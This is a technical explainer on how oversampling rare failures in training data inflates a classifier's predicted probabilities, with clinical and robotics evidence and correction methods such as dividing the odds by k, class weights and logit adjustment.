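# Inflated failure probabilities from oversampled training data, and how to correct them

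## What does a model learn when its training data contain too many failures?

A failure classifier takes a description of a situation and estimates the probability that a failure will follow. Engineers use these models to warn a driver, to stop a robot before it falls, or to pick the situations in which a new system most needs testing. Failures are rare in most of these settings, so developers often train the model on data in which failures are much more common than they will be in use. The model then overstates the probability of failure, sometimes by a factor of several hundred.

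Suppose a robot fails in one run out of 1,000, and its developer logs a million runs. She trains a classifier on all 1,000 failures and a random 1,000 of the 999,000 successes. Suppose also that the weather doesn't affect whether the robot fails, and that half of all runs took place under cloud. The training data then contain about 500 cloudy failures and 500 cloudy successes, so a classifier that sees only the weather learns to output 0.5, which is the correct failure rate for those data. In the full log, about 500 of the 500,000 cloudy runs failed, so the actual probability of failure under cloud is 0.001. The classifier overestimates it by a factor of 500.

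The failure rate in use, π, is how often failures occur under the conditions where the model will be used, here 0.001. The training failure rate, π′, is the share of failures in the training data, here 0.5. Developers can raise π′ above π by copying failures, discarding successes, or giving failures more weight during training. "Oversampling" here refers to all three methods because they shift the learned probabilities in the same way.

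A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a fifth of the cases it gives a probability of 0.2 should end in failure. Calibration always depends on the population of cases, and the robot's classifier is calibrated on the balanced mix but badly miscalibrated on ordinary runs. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) call the predictions of models fitted to such undersampled data "severely biased".

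### Why developers oversample failures

A model that predicts "no failure" every time is correct in 99.9 percent of the robot's runs. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi observed that standard algorithms tend to favour the more common class in this way when they maximise overall accuracy. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) gives an early example from mammography, where a decision tree was about 97 percent accurate, but labelling every case as the majority class was 97.68 percent accurate.

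This reason for oversampling is weaker than it looks because it concerns yes-or-no labels, which most algorithms assign by checking whether the probability exceeds 0.5. If a model gives a dangerous situation a probability of 0.03, the developer can still catch it by setting the alarm threshold at 0.02. Intharah and colleagues reviewed 25 years of work on SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class. They found that its advantage shrinks in independent studies when the comparison includes a strong learning algorithm and a tuned threshold. The same studies found that resampling damages calibration. They used tabular data, so they don't show how much oversampling helps a neural network that processes camera images or joint angles.

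The stronger reasons concern learning itself. Neural networks learn from small batches, and with one failure per 1,000 runs, about 77 percent of batches of 256 runs contain no failure. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analysed how rarity affects the gradient, the direction in which each batch pushes the network's parameters. They assume that ordinary events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so an estimate built from the rare events alone has the same mean as the usual estimate. Under a further independence assumption, the usual estimate has at least 1/q times the variance of the rare-event estimate, where q is the probability of the rare event. For the robot, 1/q is 1,000.

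The theorem suits Liu and Feng's earlier task of teaching simulated vehicles to provoke accidents in safety tests, because uneventful driving carries little information about how to do that. It does not justify dropping the successes from a failure classifier's training data. Successes push the predicted probability of failure down and failures push it up, and the correct probability lies where the two balance, so without successes every prediction climbs towards 1.

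When an agent rarely fails, its own records contain too few failures to train a classifier. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 episodes of training, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls from it would have taken far more episodes than training it, so they trained a failure predictor on records of earlier versions that fell more often, with each record marked by version. They used the predictor to choose test situations. Only relative risk matters for this, because multiplying every prediction by the same constant leaves the choice unchanged. In the median case, testing the chosen situations produced a fall in about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing.

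### Failure value functions and the "safety paradox"

A failure classifier learns from finished runs, each with a label of 1 for failure or 0 for success. A failure value function answers a similar question for an agent that acts step by step: from state s, how likely is the agent to fail eventually? Write V(s) for that probability, and let c(s) equal 1 if s is itself a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

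V(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E denotes the average over the states that might come next, given how the agent behaves. If the agent has already failed, the value is 1. If not, the value is the average of the values one step later. An episode that ends without failure contributes 0.

V(s′) is unknown during training, so the usual method substitutes the model's current estimate. The right-hand side, computed this way from an observed next state, is a bootstrapped target. Because this target contains the model's own predictions, the effect of oversampling on it needs separate treatment. The derivation below applies to labels from finished runs.

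A shortage of failures also harms value functions. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes a simulated walking robot that must follow a circle without crossing a boundary on either side. It reports that a value function trained only on safe data could not distinguish states from which the robot could stay safe from states in which failure was already inevitable, and the resulting controller produced many violations. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) identifies a similar gap in a robot that handles a bag. A cautious controller seldom drags the bag along the table, so the value function has little basis for judging that action when a less cautious controller proposes it. To fill such gaps, the developer has to produce new failures rather than copy old ones.

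The shortage gets worse as the agent improves, because a safer agent has fewer safety-critical events to learn from (Liu and Feng, 2024). In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe a loop they call the safety paradox. A safer agent commits fewer violations, so its value function has fewer examples to learn from and becomes less accurate. Because the agent relies on that function, it then becomes less safe again.

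Their theoretical results are narrower than the name suggests. They study a discounted function related to V, the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is slightly below 1, so that later violations count for less. They estimate this function by averaging over K runs from a single state, and they prove an upper bound on the relative error that grows with the variance of N. They also prove, under assumptions about the dynamics, that a safer agent has a larger variance of N in states far from a violation. Both results apply only to states from which a violation is certain to occur eventually.

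The upper bound can rise without the error rising. The theorem also holds K fixed, so it covers the growing difficulty of averaging failure times but not the shortage of failures in a training set. For the undiscounted probability V (γ = 1), the bound is trivially zero, because every run from a doomed state ends in failure and the estimate is exactly 1.

The experiments are better evidence. Yang and colleagues trained agents on 14 simulated tasks, with and without a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the first. Violations made up less than 1 percent of the stored samples in nearly every task without the second policy, and most tasks had about ten times as many with it. They measured the value function's error on 100,000 states in four of the tasks, and the errors clustered much more tightly around zero when the second policy had contributed data. This fits the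 claim that more violations improve the estimates, but the second policy also supplied different situations, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

More violations in the training data did not always help either. The second policy switches on when the share of states that the agent judges safe exceeds a threshold. Lowering that threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, so that the second policy is used more often, raised the average normalised rate of violations over eight tasks from 0.001 to 0.020. Yang and colleagues suspect that a severe shift in the data caused the increase. Almost all of it came from one task, in which a simulated car pushes an object, so the result is evidence of a problem with that task more than of a general limit.

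### Oversampling multiplies the odds of failure

The size of the inflation follows from Bayes' rule if we assume prior shift, also known as label shift. This is a change in how common each class is while the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. The robot's developer caused such a shift by keeping all the failures and a random sample of the successes, which changed their proportions but left the cases in each class representative.

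Let x be the description of a situation, f(x) its frequency among failures and g(x) its frequency among successes. Let p be the probability of failure given x in use, and p′ the same probability in the training data. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule reads

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [f(x) / g(x)]

for the world, and

p′ / (1 − p′) = [π′ / (1 − π′)] × [f(x) / g(x)]

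for the training data. Under prior shift f and g are the same in both lines. Dividing the second line by the first therefore removes them, and with them every trace of x:

p′ / (1 − p′) = k × p / (1 − p), where k = [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

The number k is the odds factor. Oversampling multiplies the odds of failure by the same k for every input, however safe or dangerous. Solving for p′ gives

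p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and stressed that it relates true probabilities under two base rates, however a developer estimates them. A classifier learns to output p′ because the usual training objectives, log loss and squared error, are lowest when the output for each input equals the frequency of failure among the training cases with that input. If a network fits its training data poorly, its outputs will also differ from p′.

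For the robot, the odds of failure are 1 to 999 in use and 1 to 1 in training, so k = 999. Counting gives the same answer, because each success in the mix stands for 999 successes in the log. An output of 0.9 means nine failures for every success in the mix, which corresponds to nine failures for every 999 successes in use, or a failure probability of 9 in 1,008.

| Classifier's output | Probability of failure in use | Overstated by a factor of |
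|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00011 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 101 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 2 |

Oversampling multiplies the odds of failure by a constant factor, but the factor by which it inflates the probability varies. In very safe situations the model overstates the probability by nearly the full factor of 999. When failure is certain, p and p′ are both 1, so there is no overstatement. The absolute gap is largest at a true probability of about 0.03, for which the model outputs 0.97. The harm from oversampling therefore depends on how well the description x predicts the outcome. If x determined the outcome in every case, all the true probabilities would be 0 or 1 and the half-and-half mix would cause no inflation. The cloudy-day classifier is at the opposite extreme, because its input carries no information, and it inflates every estimate 500-fold.

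Real projects work with failures rarer than the robot's. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure predictor for a simulated lunar lander, built from data with 12,600 non-failures per failure. Fully balancing the data would give k = 12,600, and an output of 0.5 would then mean a failure probability of about 0.00008. The actual factor is harder to state because the network mixes features from a branch that receives balanced data with features from one that receives the natural proportions, and the last stage of training uses only episodes that ended in failure.

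Bai and colleagues report that the finished model correctly identifies 99.18 percent of the failures and 99.06 percent of the non-failures. At the ratio of non-failures to failures in their training data, the other 0.94 percent of non-failures would produce about 118 false alarms for every real failure. They present the model's outputs as probabilities but report no measure of calibration, so readers cannot tell from the results whether a situation scored at 0.5 fails half the time or once in thousands of cases.

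The formula is exact only under prior shift, and several common ways of obtaining more failures break that condition. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) points out that randomly undersampling the majority class leaves the distribution of cases within each class unchanged, whereas SMOTE creates new failures by interpolating between recorded ones, which changes what a typical failure looks like. Failures recorded when the agent was less skilled, or produced by a second policy that searches for violations, can also differ from those of the agent in use. In such data f(x) changes along with π, so no single k describes the error.

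## How large is the error in practice, and what does it leave intact?

Under prior shift, balancing a dataset multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same k. Several medical research groups have measured how this affects predicted probabilities, which need to be accurate because doctors use a patient's estimated risk to choose a treatment. Balancing is also common in medical research. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning in surgery, found 131 studies in which the rarer outcome made up less than 20 percent of cases. Of the studies that corrected for the imbalance, 45 (65 percent) resampled their data.

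### Predicted risks rise by about the factor k

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The models predicted events such as undiagnosed diabetes, low blood sugar and death in intensive care, which occurred in 1.9 to 34.9 percent of cases. They trained each model on the original data and on three versions with equal numbers of events and non-events, made by copying events (random oversampling), discarding non-events (random undersampling) or adding artificial events (SMOTE). The test data kept their original proportions, so the models trained on balanced data had the same mismatch between training and test data as the robot's classifier.

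One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Balancing raised the median score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. In the coronary dataset, where 11.1 percent of patients had obstructed arteries, random oversampling raised the score of a logistic regression from 0.089 to 0.201. The balanced model's probabilities were therefore less accurate than predicting 11.1 percent for every patient, which would have scored 0.099.

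The calibration intercept measures whether predictions are too high or too low on average. It is the constant a that best fits

log-odds of the event = a + log-odds predicted by the model

on the test data. An intercept of zero is ideal, and a negative one means that the model overstates risk. Under prior shift the predicted log-odds are too high by ln k, so the intercept should be −ln k. The table compares this prediction with the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues measured, using one model from each of six datasets.

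| Outcome and model | Event rate | −ln k | Original data | Random oversampling | Random undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
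| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |

Undersampling comes within 0.25 of the prediction in every row, and all three methods come close to it for logistic regression. For coronary disease, k is 8, so a patient whose actual risk is 5 percent would receive an estimate of about 30 percent.

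The other four datasets are harder to interpret. The sepsis results appear to treat survival as the event, which reverses the sign of the intercept, and their intercepts of 2.53 and 2.54 match the predicted 2.53. For weekly low blood sugar, XGBoost's intercepts were close to −1, although the reported event rate of 9.6 percent implies −2.24. That rate is probably wrong for these data, because at that rate a calibrated model would have a Brier score of at most 0.087, and the nearly calibrated model trained on the original data scored 0.138. The models for cardiovascular death and for low blood sugar in intensive care heavily overstated risk even when trained on the original data, so they provide little evidence about the effect of balancing.

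The table also contains a real departure from the formula. After random oversampling, the gradient boosting model for death within 48 hours had an intercept of −0.91, whereas the formula predicts −3.03. Gradient boosting combines many decision trees and can fit its training data very closely, so the model probably memorised the copied events. It would then have behaved as if the inputs determined the outcome, and balancing causes no inflation in that case.

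Memorising causes a different error, which shows up in the calibration slope. This is the coefficient b in

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model

The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. Random oversampling lowered this gradient boosting model's slope from 0.87 to 0.66. Multiplying the odds by a constant k doesn't change the slope, so no value of k can reverse that drop.

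Andersen and colleagues extended earlier work to more datasets and algorithms. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) studied 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, a fifth of whom had cancer. They fitted logistic regressions to data from 2,695 of the women, using age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths inside it. For the remaining women, the calibration intercept was about 0.06 without balancing. With balancing, it was between −1.50 and −1.32, close to −ln k, which is −1.44.

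They also ran simulations with event rates of 30, 10 and 1 percent. The median intercepts after balancing were −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5 or lower, close to the −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60 that the formula gives. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) formally derived the relation between the two sets of probabilities, which also yields a correction formula. They found very poor calibration in balanced models, in simulations and in data from a large stroke trial.

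Not every study finds that oversampling harms calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for comparisons of models trained with and without oversampling. Of the 14 studies that measured calibration, 9 found it worse after oversampling, 4 found no harm and 1 had mixed results.

### Ranking barely changes

p′ always increases with p, so prior shift alone cannot change the order in which a model ranks patients. Balancing can change the ranking only by changing how well the model fits.

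The usual measure of ranking is ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the event a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Andersen and colleagues found median changes in ROC-AUC of −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. In the coronary dataset, random oversampling left ROC-AUC at 0.76 but more than doubled the Brier score.

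ROC-AUC can be high even when most alarms are false, because it doesn't depend on how rare the event is. A second measure, PR-AUC, summarises the trade-off between the share of events a model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. SMOTE lowered PR-AUC by a median of 0.03. Andersen and colleagues give a drop of 0.1 for the other two methods, but their results for individual models show a median drop of about 0.01, so the larger figure is probably a misprint.

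The earlier studies agree for logistic regression. In the ovarian data, ROC-AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 with every method. van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and event rate, with 2,000 runs of each. Balancing didn't systematically improve ROC-AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which C. Yang and colleagues built 1,566 models from four health databases and tested them on outside data. Random over- and undersampling generally didn't improve ranking, and both led to overestimated risks.

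### A lower threshold catches as many events

Balancing makes a classifier catch more events if the alarm threshold stays at 0.5. In the ovarian data, the unbalanced logistic regression flagged only 31 percent of the cancers at that threshold (its sensitivity) and left 96 percent of the cases without cancer unflagged (its specificity).

van den Goorbergh and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, and left the model alone. They compared this with balanced models at a threshold of 0.5. Both approaches gave sensitivities of 69 to 75 percent and specificities of 74 to 78 percent.

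The formula explains why the results are so similar. A model trained on equal numbers of events and non-events outputs more than 0.5 when kp is greater than 1 − p. With full balancing, k is (1 − π)/π, so the condition becomes

p / (1 − p) > π / (1 − π)

which holds exactly when p is greater than π. A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced model therefore selects the same patients as a threshold of π on the original model, provided that both models fit equally well. The balanced model has changed the threshold without the developer choosing it. There is no reason to think that π is the right threshold, which should depend on the costs of missed events and false alarms.

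Intharah and colleagues tested this in their own benchmark. One of their metrics was G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is high only when both are high. SMOTE gave a higher G-mean than no resampling in 83.5 percent of dataset-algorithm pairings, but a higher ROC-AUC in only 49.7 percent and a higher PR-AUC in 34.3 percent. For the two strong algorithms, random forest and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE on G-mean by a median of about 0.04.

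Developers can easily miss that resampling has distorted a model's probabilities. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied resampling to a practical problem, and only 2 of them assessed calibration. In 46 of the 110, the researchers computed their reported results on test data they had also resampled. A model trained on balanced data can look well calibrated on such test data because both sets have the same artificial event rate.

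### Why SMOTE does more than change the event rate

SMOTE's artificial failures also change f(x), the distribution of situations among failures. The method takes a recorded failure xᵢ, picks one of its nearest neighbours xⱼ among the other failures, usually from the closest five, and places an artificial failure on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot fell once while carrying a heavy load on a level floor and once while carrying nothing up a steep ramp. SMOTE might add a fall with half the load on a gentle ramp, where the robot may be perfectly stable. In medical records, Andersen and colleagues warn, interpolation can produce combinations of laboratory values that no real patient could have.

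Let f̃(x) be the distribution of failures in the training data after SMOTE has added its own. The odds that the model learns are then

p′ / (1 − p′) = k × [f̃(x) / f(x)] × p / (1 − p)

The ratio in the middle varies with x, so the odds are no longer inflated by the same factor everywhere. Intharah and colleagues review theoretical results showing that the density of SMOTE's artificial points vanishes near the edge of the region where real failures occur, so the model should inflate the odds less for unusual failures than for typical ones.

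With many input features, SMOTE preserves the average failure but reduces the spread around it. If the two parents were independent draws from the same distribution, the artificial points would have two thirds of the original variance, which is the average of (1 − λ)² + λ² over the interpolation weight λ. Real neighbours lie closer together than random pairs, so the loss is smaller with few features.

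The size of this distortion depends on the model. For the logistic regressions in the table above, SMOTE's intercepts stay close to −ln k. But on the undiagnosed diabetes data, Andersen and colleagues found that SMOTE lowered the ROC-AUC of AutoGluon, which automatically combines several algorithms, from 0.84 to 0.73. The calibration slope fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so predictions became far too extreme.

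*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* compared the methods on five datasets with two kinds of tree ensemble. It measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies when predictions are sorted into ten bins. SMOTE raised ECE only from 0.052 to 0.061. The formula that corrects undersampled models did not fix SMOTE's error, but fitting a new mapping from scores to probabilities on held-out data reduced ECE to 0.021.

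SMOTE did little harm in that experiment, but this is weak evidence that it is safe for rare failures. In four of the five datasets, the minority class made up at least 23.9 percent of cases, so k was about 3 at most. Tree ensembles may also reduce the visible effect. A fully grown tree keeps splitting the data until each branch contains only one class, and copying or reweighting cases cannot change the proportions within such a branch. This could also explain why random forests often stayed calibrated after random oversampling in the simulations in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024). They did not stay calibrated on the hospital data in the same paper.

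### When can rebalancing improve ranking?

The best evidence for rebalancing comes from older or weaker learning algorithms. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark in which Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. Plain SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the widest gap between two classes, from 0.857 to 0.900. It raised a single decision tree's average from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark included no strong tree ensembles. Elor and Averbuch-Elor included some in a later comparison and found that balancing helped weak algorithms but did not improve the predictions of strong ones.

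Carriero and colleagues show how much the results depend on the algorithm. They simulated patients with eight predictors and trained models on 1,797 of them, about 36 of whom had the event. The table gives the median ROC-AUC over 2,000 runs.

| Learning algorithm | No balancing | Random oversampling | Random undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
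| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Undersampling greatly improved the support vector machine's ranking of patients and gave a calibration slope of 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. A developer committed to that algorithm would benefit from undersampling and then correcting the probabilities. Oversampling also improved the ranking but left a slope of 0.14, which the recalibration Carriero and colleagues applied cannot fix because it adjusts only the intercept. However, no model trained on balanced data ranked patients better than ordinary logistic regression without balancing. The simulated data suit logistic regression well, so this may not hold for camera images or other complicated inputs.

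They then predicted death within 90 days for patients in MIMIC-III, an intensive care database from a Boston hospital. They trained on 976 patients, 166 of whom died, and tested on 33,122 others. Every balanced model overestimated risk. Resampling worsened the ranking for every algorithm except the support vector machine, which improved slightly. A random forest trained on the original data ranked patients best.

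Modern algorithms sometimes benefit from resampling. Andersen and colleagues found one clear case, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million measurements in intensive care. Undersampling raised its ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its PR-AUC from 0.22 to 0.19. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, SMOTE raised average ROC-AUC from 0.850 to 0.867. Giving the minority class more weight achieved 0.861, so most of the gain did not require artificial cases. On a larger set of tasks, Intharah and colleagues found no difference in ROC-AUC between SMOTE and no resampling for either of their strong algorithms. In a separate experiment on 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered the ROC-AUC of TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of artificial tables, by a median of 0.017.

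Published gains are also somewhat suspect because of a common testing mistake. Of the 110 applied papers that Intharah and colleagues read, 46 resampled the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. This puts copies or blends of test cases in the training data, which inflates the test scores. In research on predicting premature birth, more than 20 studies reported nearly perfect results, but performance fell sharply when other researchers split the data before resampling.

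Having very few minority cases is a harder problem than having unbalanced classes. The software company Probabl's tutorial *Imbalanced classification* warns that a dataset with fewer than about 1,000 rare cases has the usual problems of a small dataset, whatever its total size. Undersampling makes this worse by shrinking the majority class too. In one simulation by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events for a model with 24 predictors, and the standard logistic regression failed to converge.

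*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reports a similar loss of calibration on a dataset with only 34 minority cases, where undersampling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. It attributes most of the increase to the small training set, because a random sample of the same size gave nearly the same error. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of small size from that of prior shift. A classifier that learned nothing from a balanced sample would output 0.5 for every case, which gives an ECE of about 0.49 at this event rate. Prior shift alone could account for an error this large.

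Developers can also rebalance less aggressively. *Hip fracture risk prediction in older adults* (2026) compared several ratios of patients with and without a fracture. Among people aged 75 and over, models trained on ratios closer to the actual rate generally ranked patients better, and the best model used 30 patients without a fracture for each one with a fracture. Its probabilities were still poor, with a calibration slope of 0.28 before recalibration and 0.72 after.

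The argument for rebalancing when training neural networks is that most small batches would otherwise contain no failures. The clinical studies barely test this argument, because most of their models are not neural networks and their event rates are 1 percent or higher, whereas the robot fails in 0.1 percent of runs. The closest evidence comes from classifiers with many categories, most of them rare. Intharah and colleagues describe work by Kang and colleagues, who trained a network on the natural proportions and then retrained only its final classification stage on balanced data. This worked better than balancing from the start, which suggests that a network can learn useful features of rare cases without seeing them at an inflated rate throughout training.

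## How are the probabilities corrected when both failure rates are known?

A developer who knows the failure rate in use, π, and the training failure rate, π′, can calculate the odds factor k and remove the inflation. She can change the model's outputs after training, or change the loss it minimises during training. Under prior shift, every standard method gives the same probabilities if the model has learned the correct probabilities for its training data. Real models often get those probabilities wrong, and then the choice of method matters.

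### Dividing the odds by k

Oversampling multiplies the odds of failure by k, so the simplest correction divides them by k. In terms of probabilities, this gives

p = p′ / (p′ + k(1 − p′))

This is Elkan's formula applied in reverse. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) derived the version for undersampling in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*. If the developer keeps all the failures and a random fraction b of the successes, then k = 1/b, so she can correct the probabilities without knowing π.

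The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds:

log-odds of p = log-odds of p′ − ln k

The last layer of a neural network classifier usually computes log-odds and converts them to a probability, so the developer can correct the network by subtracting ln k from the constant term in that layer. For the robot that fails once in 1,000 runs, ln k is 6.9.

Statisticians used this correction for logistic regression long before neural networks were common. A logistic regression assumes that

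log-odds of failure = α + βx

where α is the intercept and β measures the effect of the input x. Oversampling adds ln k to the right-hand side, which changes the intercept to α + ln k and leaves β alone. This explains why medical researchers can run a case-control study, in which they compare patients who have a rare disease with a sample of people who don't. Such a study overstates everyone's absolute risk but still measures the effect of smoking or age correctly.

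King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the same design to political scientists who study wars. Their data covered 303,814 pairs of countries, each observed for one year, of which only 1,042 were at war. They argued that researchers could collect all the wars and a small sample of the peaceful pairs, subtract ln k from the fitted intercept, and save up to 99 percent of the variable costs of collecting data. According to King and Zeng, epidemiologists usually credit the intercept result to Prentice and Pyke (1979), while econometricians credit Manski and Lerman (1977).

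King and Zeng also warned that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples, but this error is much too small to justify leaving some of the 999-fold inflation in place. For a simplified model that estimates only the intercept, they approximate the error in the log-odds as −1 divided by twice the number of events. Such a model would understate the odds by about 5 percent with 10 failures and about 0.5 percent with 100.

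### Changing the loss instead

The developer can also correct the probabilities during training by giving each class a weight in the loss. Let w₁ be the weight of a failure and w₀ the weight of a success. If the model outputs q for an input whose failure rate in the training data is p′, its average log loss for that input is

−w₁p′ ln q − w₀(1 − p′) ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at

q = w₁p′ / (w₁p′ + w₀(1 − p′))

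This equals p when w₀/w₁ = k. The usual choice is w₁ = π/π′ and w₀ = (1 − π)/(1 − π′). These are importance weights, because each is a class's share of cases in use divided by its share of the training data. SAS, a statistics software company, gives the same weights for adjusting a logistic regression.

The weights reverse the effect of oversampling on the loss, so they are useful only if the developer had another reason to oversample, such as saving computation or putting failures in every batch. If she instead gave failures more weight, the correction cancels that change.

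Another option is to add ln k to the model's log-odds during training and leave it out when the model is used. The model then learns the remainder, which is the correct log-odds for use. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, note that for logistic regression this gives the same result as subtracting ln k from the intercept afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a neural network with a constant term in its last layer, because that term can absorb the offset. The two versions then differ only in the constant's starting value and in any penalty on its size.

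Deep-learning researchers call this method logit adjustment. Menon and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes one such dataset, in which the most common snake species had 6,472 photographs and the rarest had 5. The aim is the opposite of correcting a failure classifier, because the training data are unbalanced and the researchers want a model that treats all species as equally common. The method subtracts the logarithm of each species' training frequency from its score after training, or adds that logarithm to the score during training. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes an extension by Hong and colleagues that replaces equal frequencies with any frequencies the developer expects in use.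 With two classes, the adjustment to the log-odds is then ln k.

### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot fails in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the model's only input is whether the floor is wet. The developer keeps all 100 failures and one in every 99 successes, so k = 99.

| Floor | Failures in the log | Successes in the log | Failures kept | Successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 60 | 990 | 60 | 10 |
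| Dry | 40 | 8,910 | 40 | 90 |

In the full log, the failure rate is 60/1,050 = 0.057 on wet floors and 40/8,950 = 0.0045 on dry ones. In the balanced data, the rates are 60/70 = 0.857 on wet floors and 40/130 = 0.308 on dry ones, so a classifier trained on those data would output these rates.

Rescaling the output for a wet floor gives 0.857 / (0.857 + 99 × 0.143) = 0.057. The same formula turns 0.308 into 0.0045.

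A logistic regression fitted to the balanced data has an intercept of −0.81, which is the log-odds of failure on a dry floor, and a coefficient of 2.60 for a wet floor. Fitting it to the full log gives the same coefficient. Subtracting ln 99 = 4.60 changes the intercept to −5.41, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.0045 on a dry floor. Adding 2.60 gives log-odds of −2.80 for a wet floor, which corresponds to a probability of 0.057.

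In the weighted loss, each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each success a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The wet runs then count as 1.2 failures and 19.8 successes, so their share of failures is 1.2/21 = 0.057. The dry runs count as 0.8 failures and 178.2 successes, so their share is 0.8/179 = 0.0045.

These numbers assume that exactly 10 of the kept successes come from wet floors. A random sample would typically miss that number by about three. Every correction would estimate the risk on wet floors at 0.080 with 7 wet successes and at 0.045 with 13. Dividing by k removes the inflation but cannot recover the information the developer discarded. If she kept 500 successes, the typical error in the number of wet ones would fall from about 30 percent to 13 percent. King and Zeng suggest that researchers will seldom want more than two to five times as many non-events as events when extra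 non-events cost something to collect.

### When the model is too simple

A logistic regression with one yes-or-no input can represent any pair of probabilities, but one with several inputs may not be able to represent the true pattern. In that case, oversampling changes the other coefficients as well as the intercept.

Fithian and Hastie show this with an invented example about oatmeal and a rare disease. A tenth of the population has a family history of the disease, and half eats oatmeal. Oatmeal raises the risk from 2 to 27 percent among people with a family history and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.005 percent for everyone else. (The paper prints 0.37 instead of 0.27, but 0.37 is the odds.) A logistic regression with a single coefficient for oatmeal cannot represent both effects, so its coefficient is a compromise between them.

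When Fithian and Hastie fit this model to the whole population, oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When they fit it to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the multiplier is 0.44, so oatmeal appears protective. Subtracting ln k adjusts only the intercept, so the oatmeal coefficient remains misleading.

The compromise changes because a given error in the log-odds has the largest effect on the predicted probability when the probability is near 0.5. In the whole population, only oatmeal eaters with a family history have a risk near that level, so the model mostly fits them. Balancing the data raises the risk of people with no family history who avoid oatmeal from 0.7 percent to about 25 percent. The model now has to fit the large difference between them and the oatmeal eaters who also have no family history.

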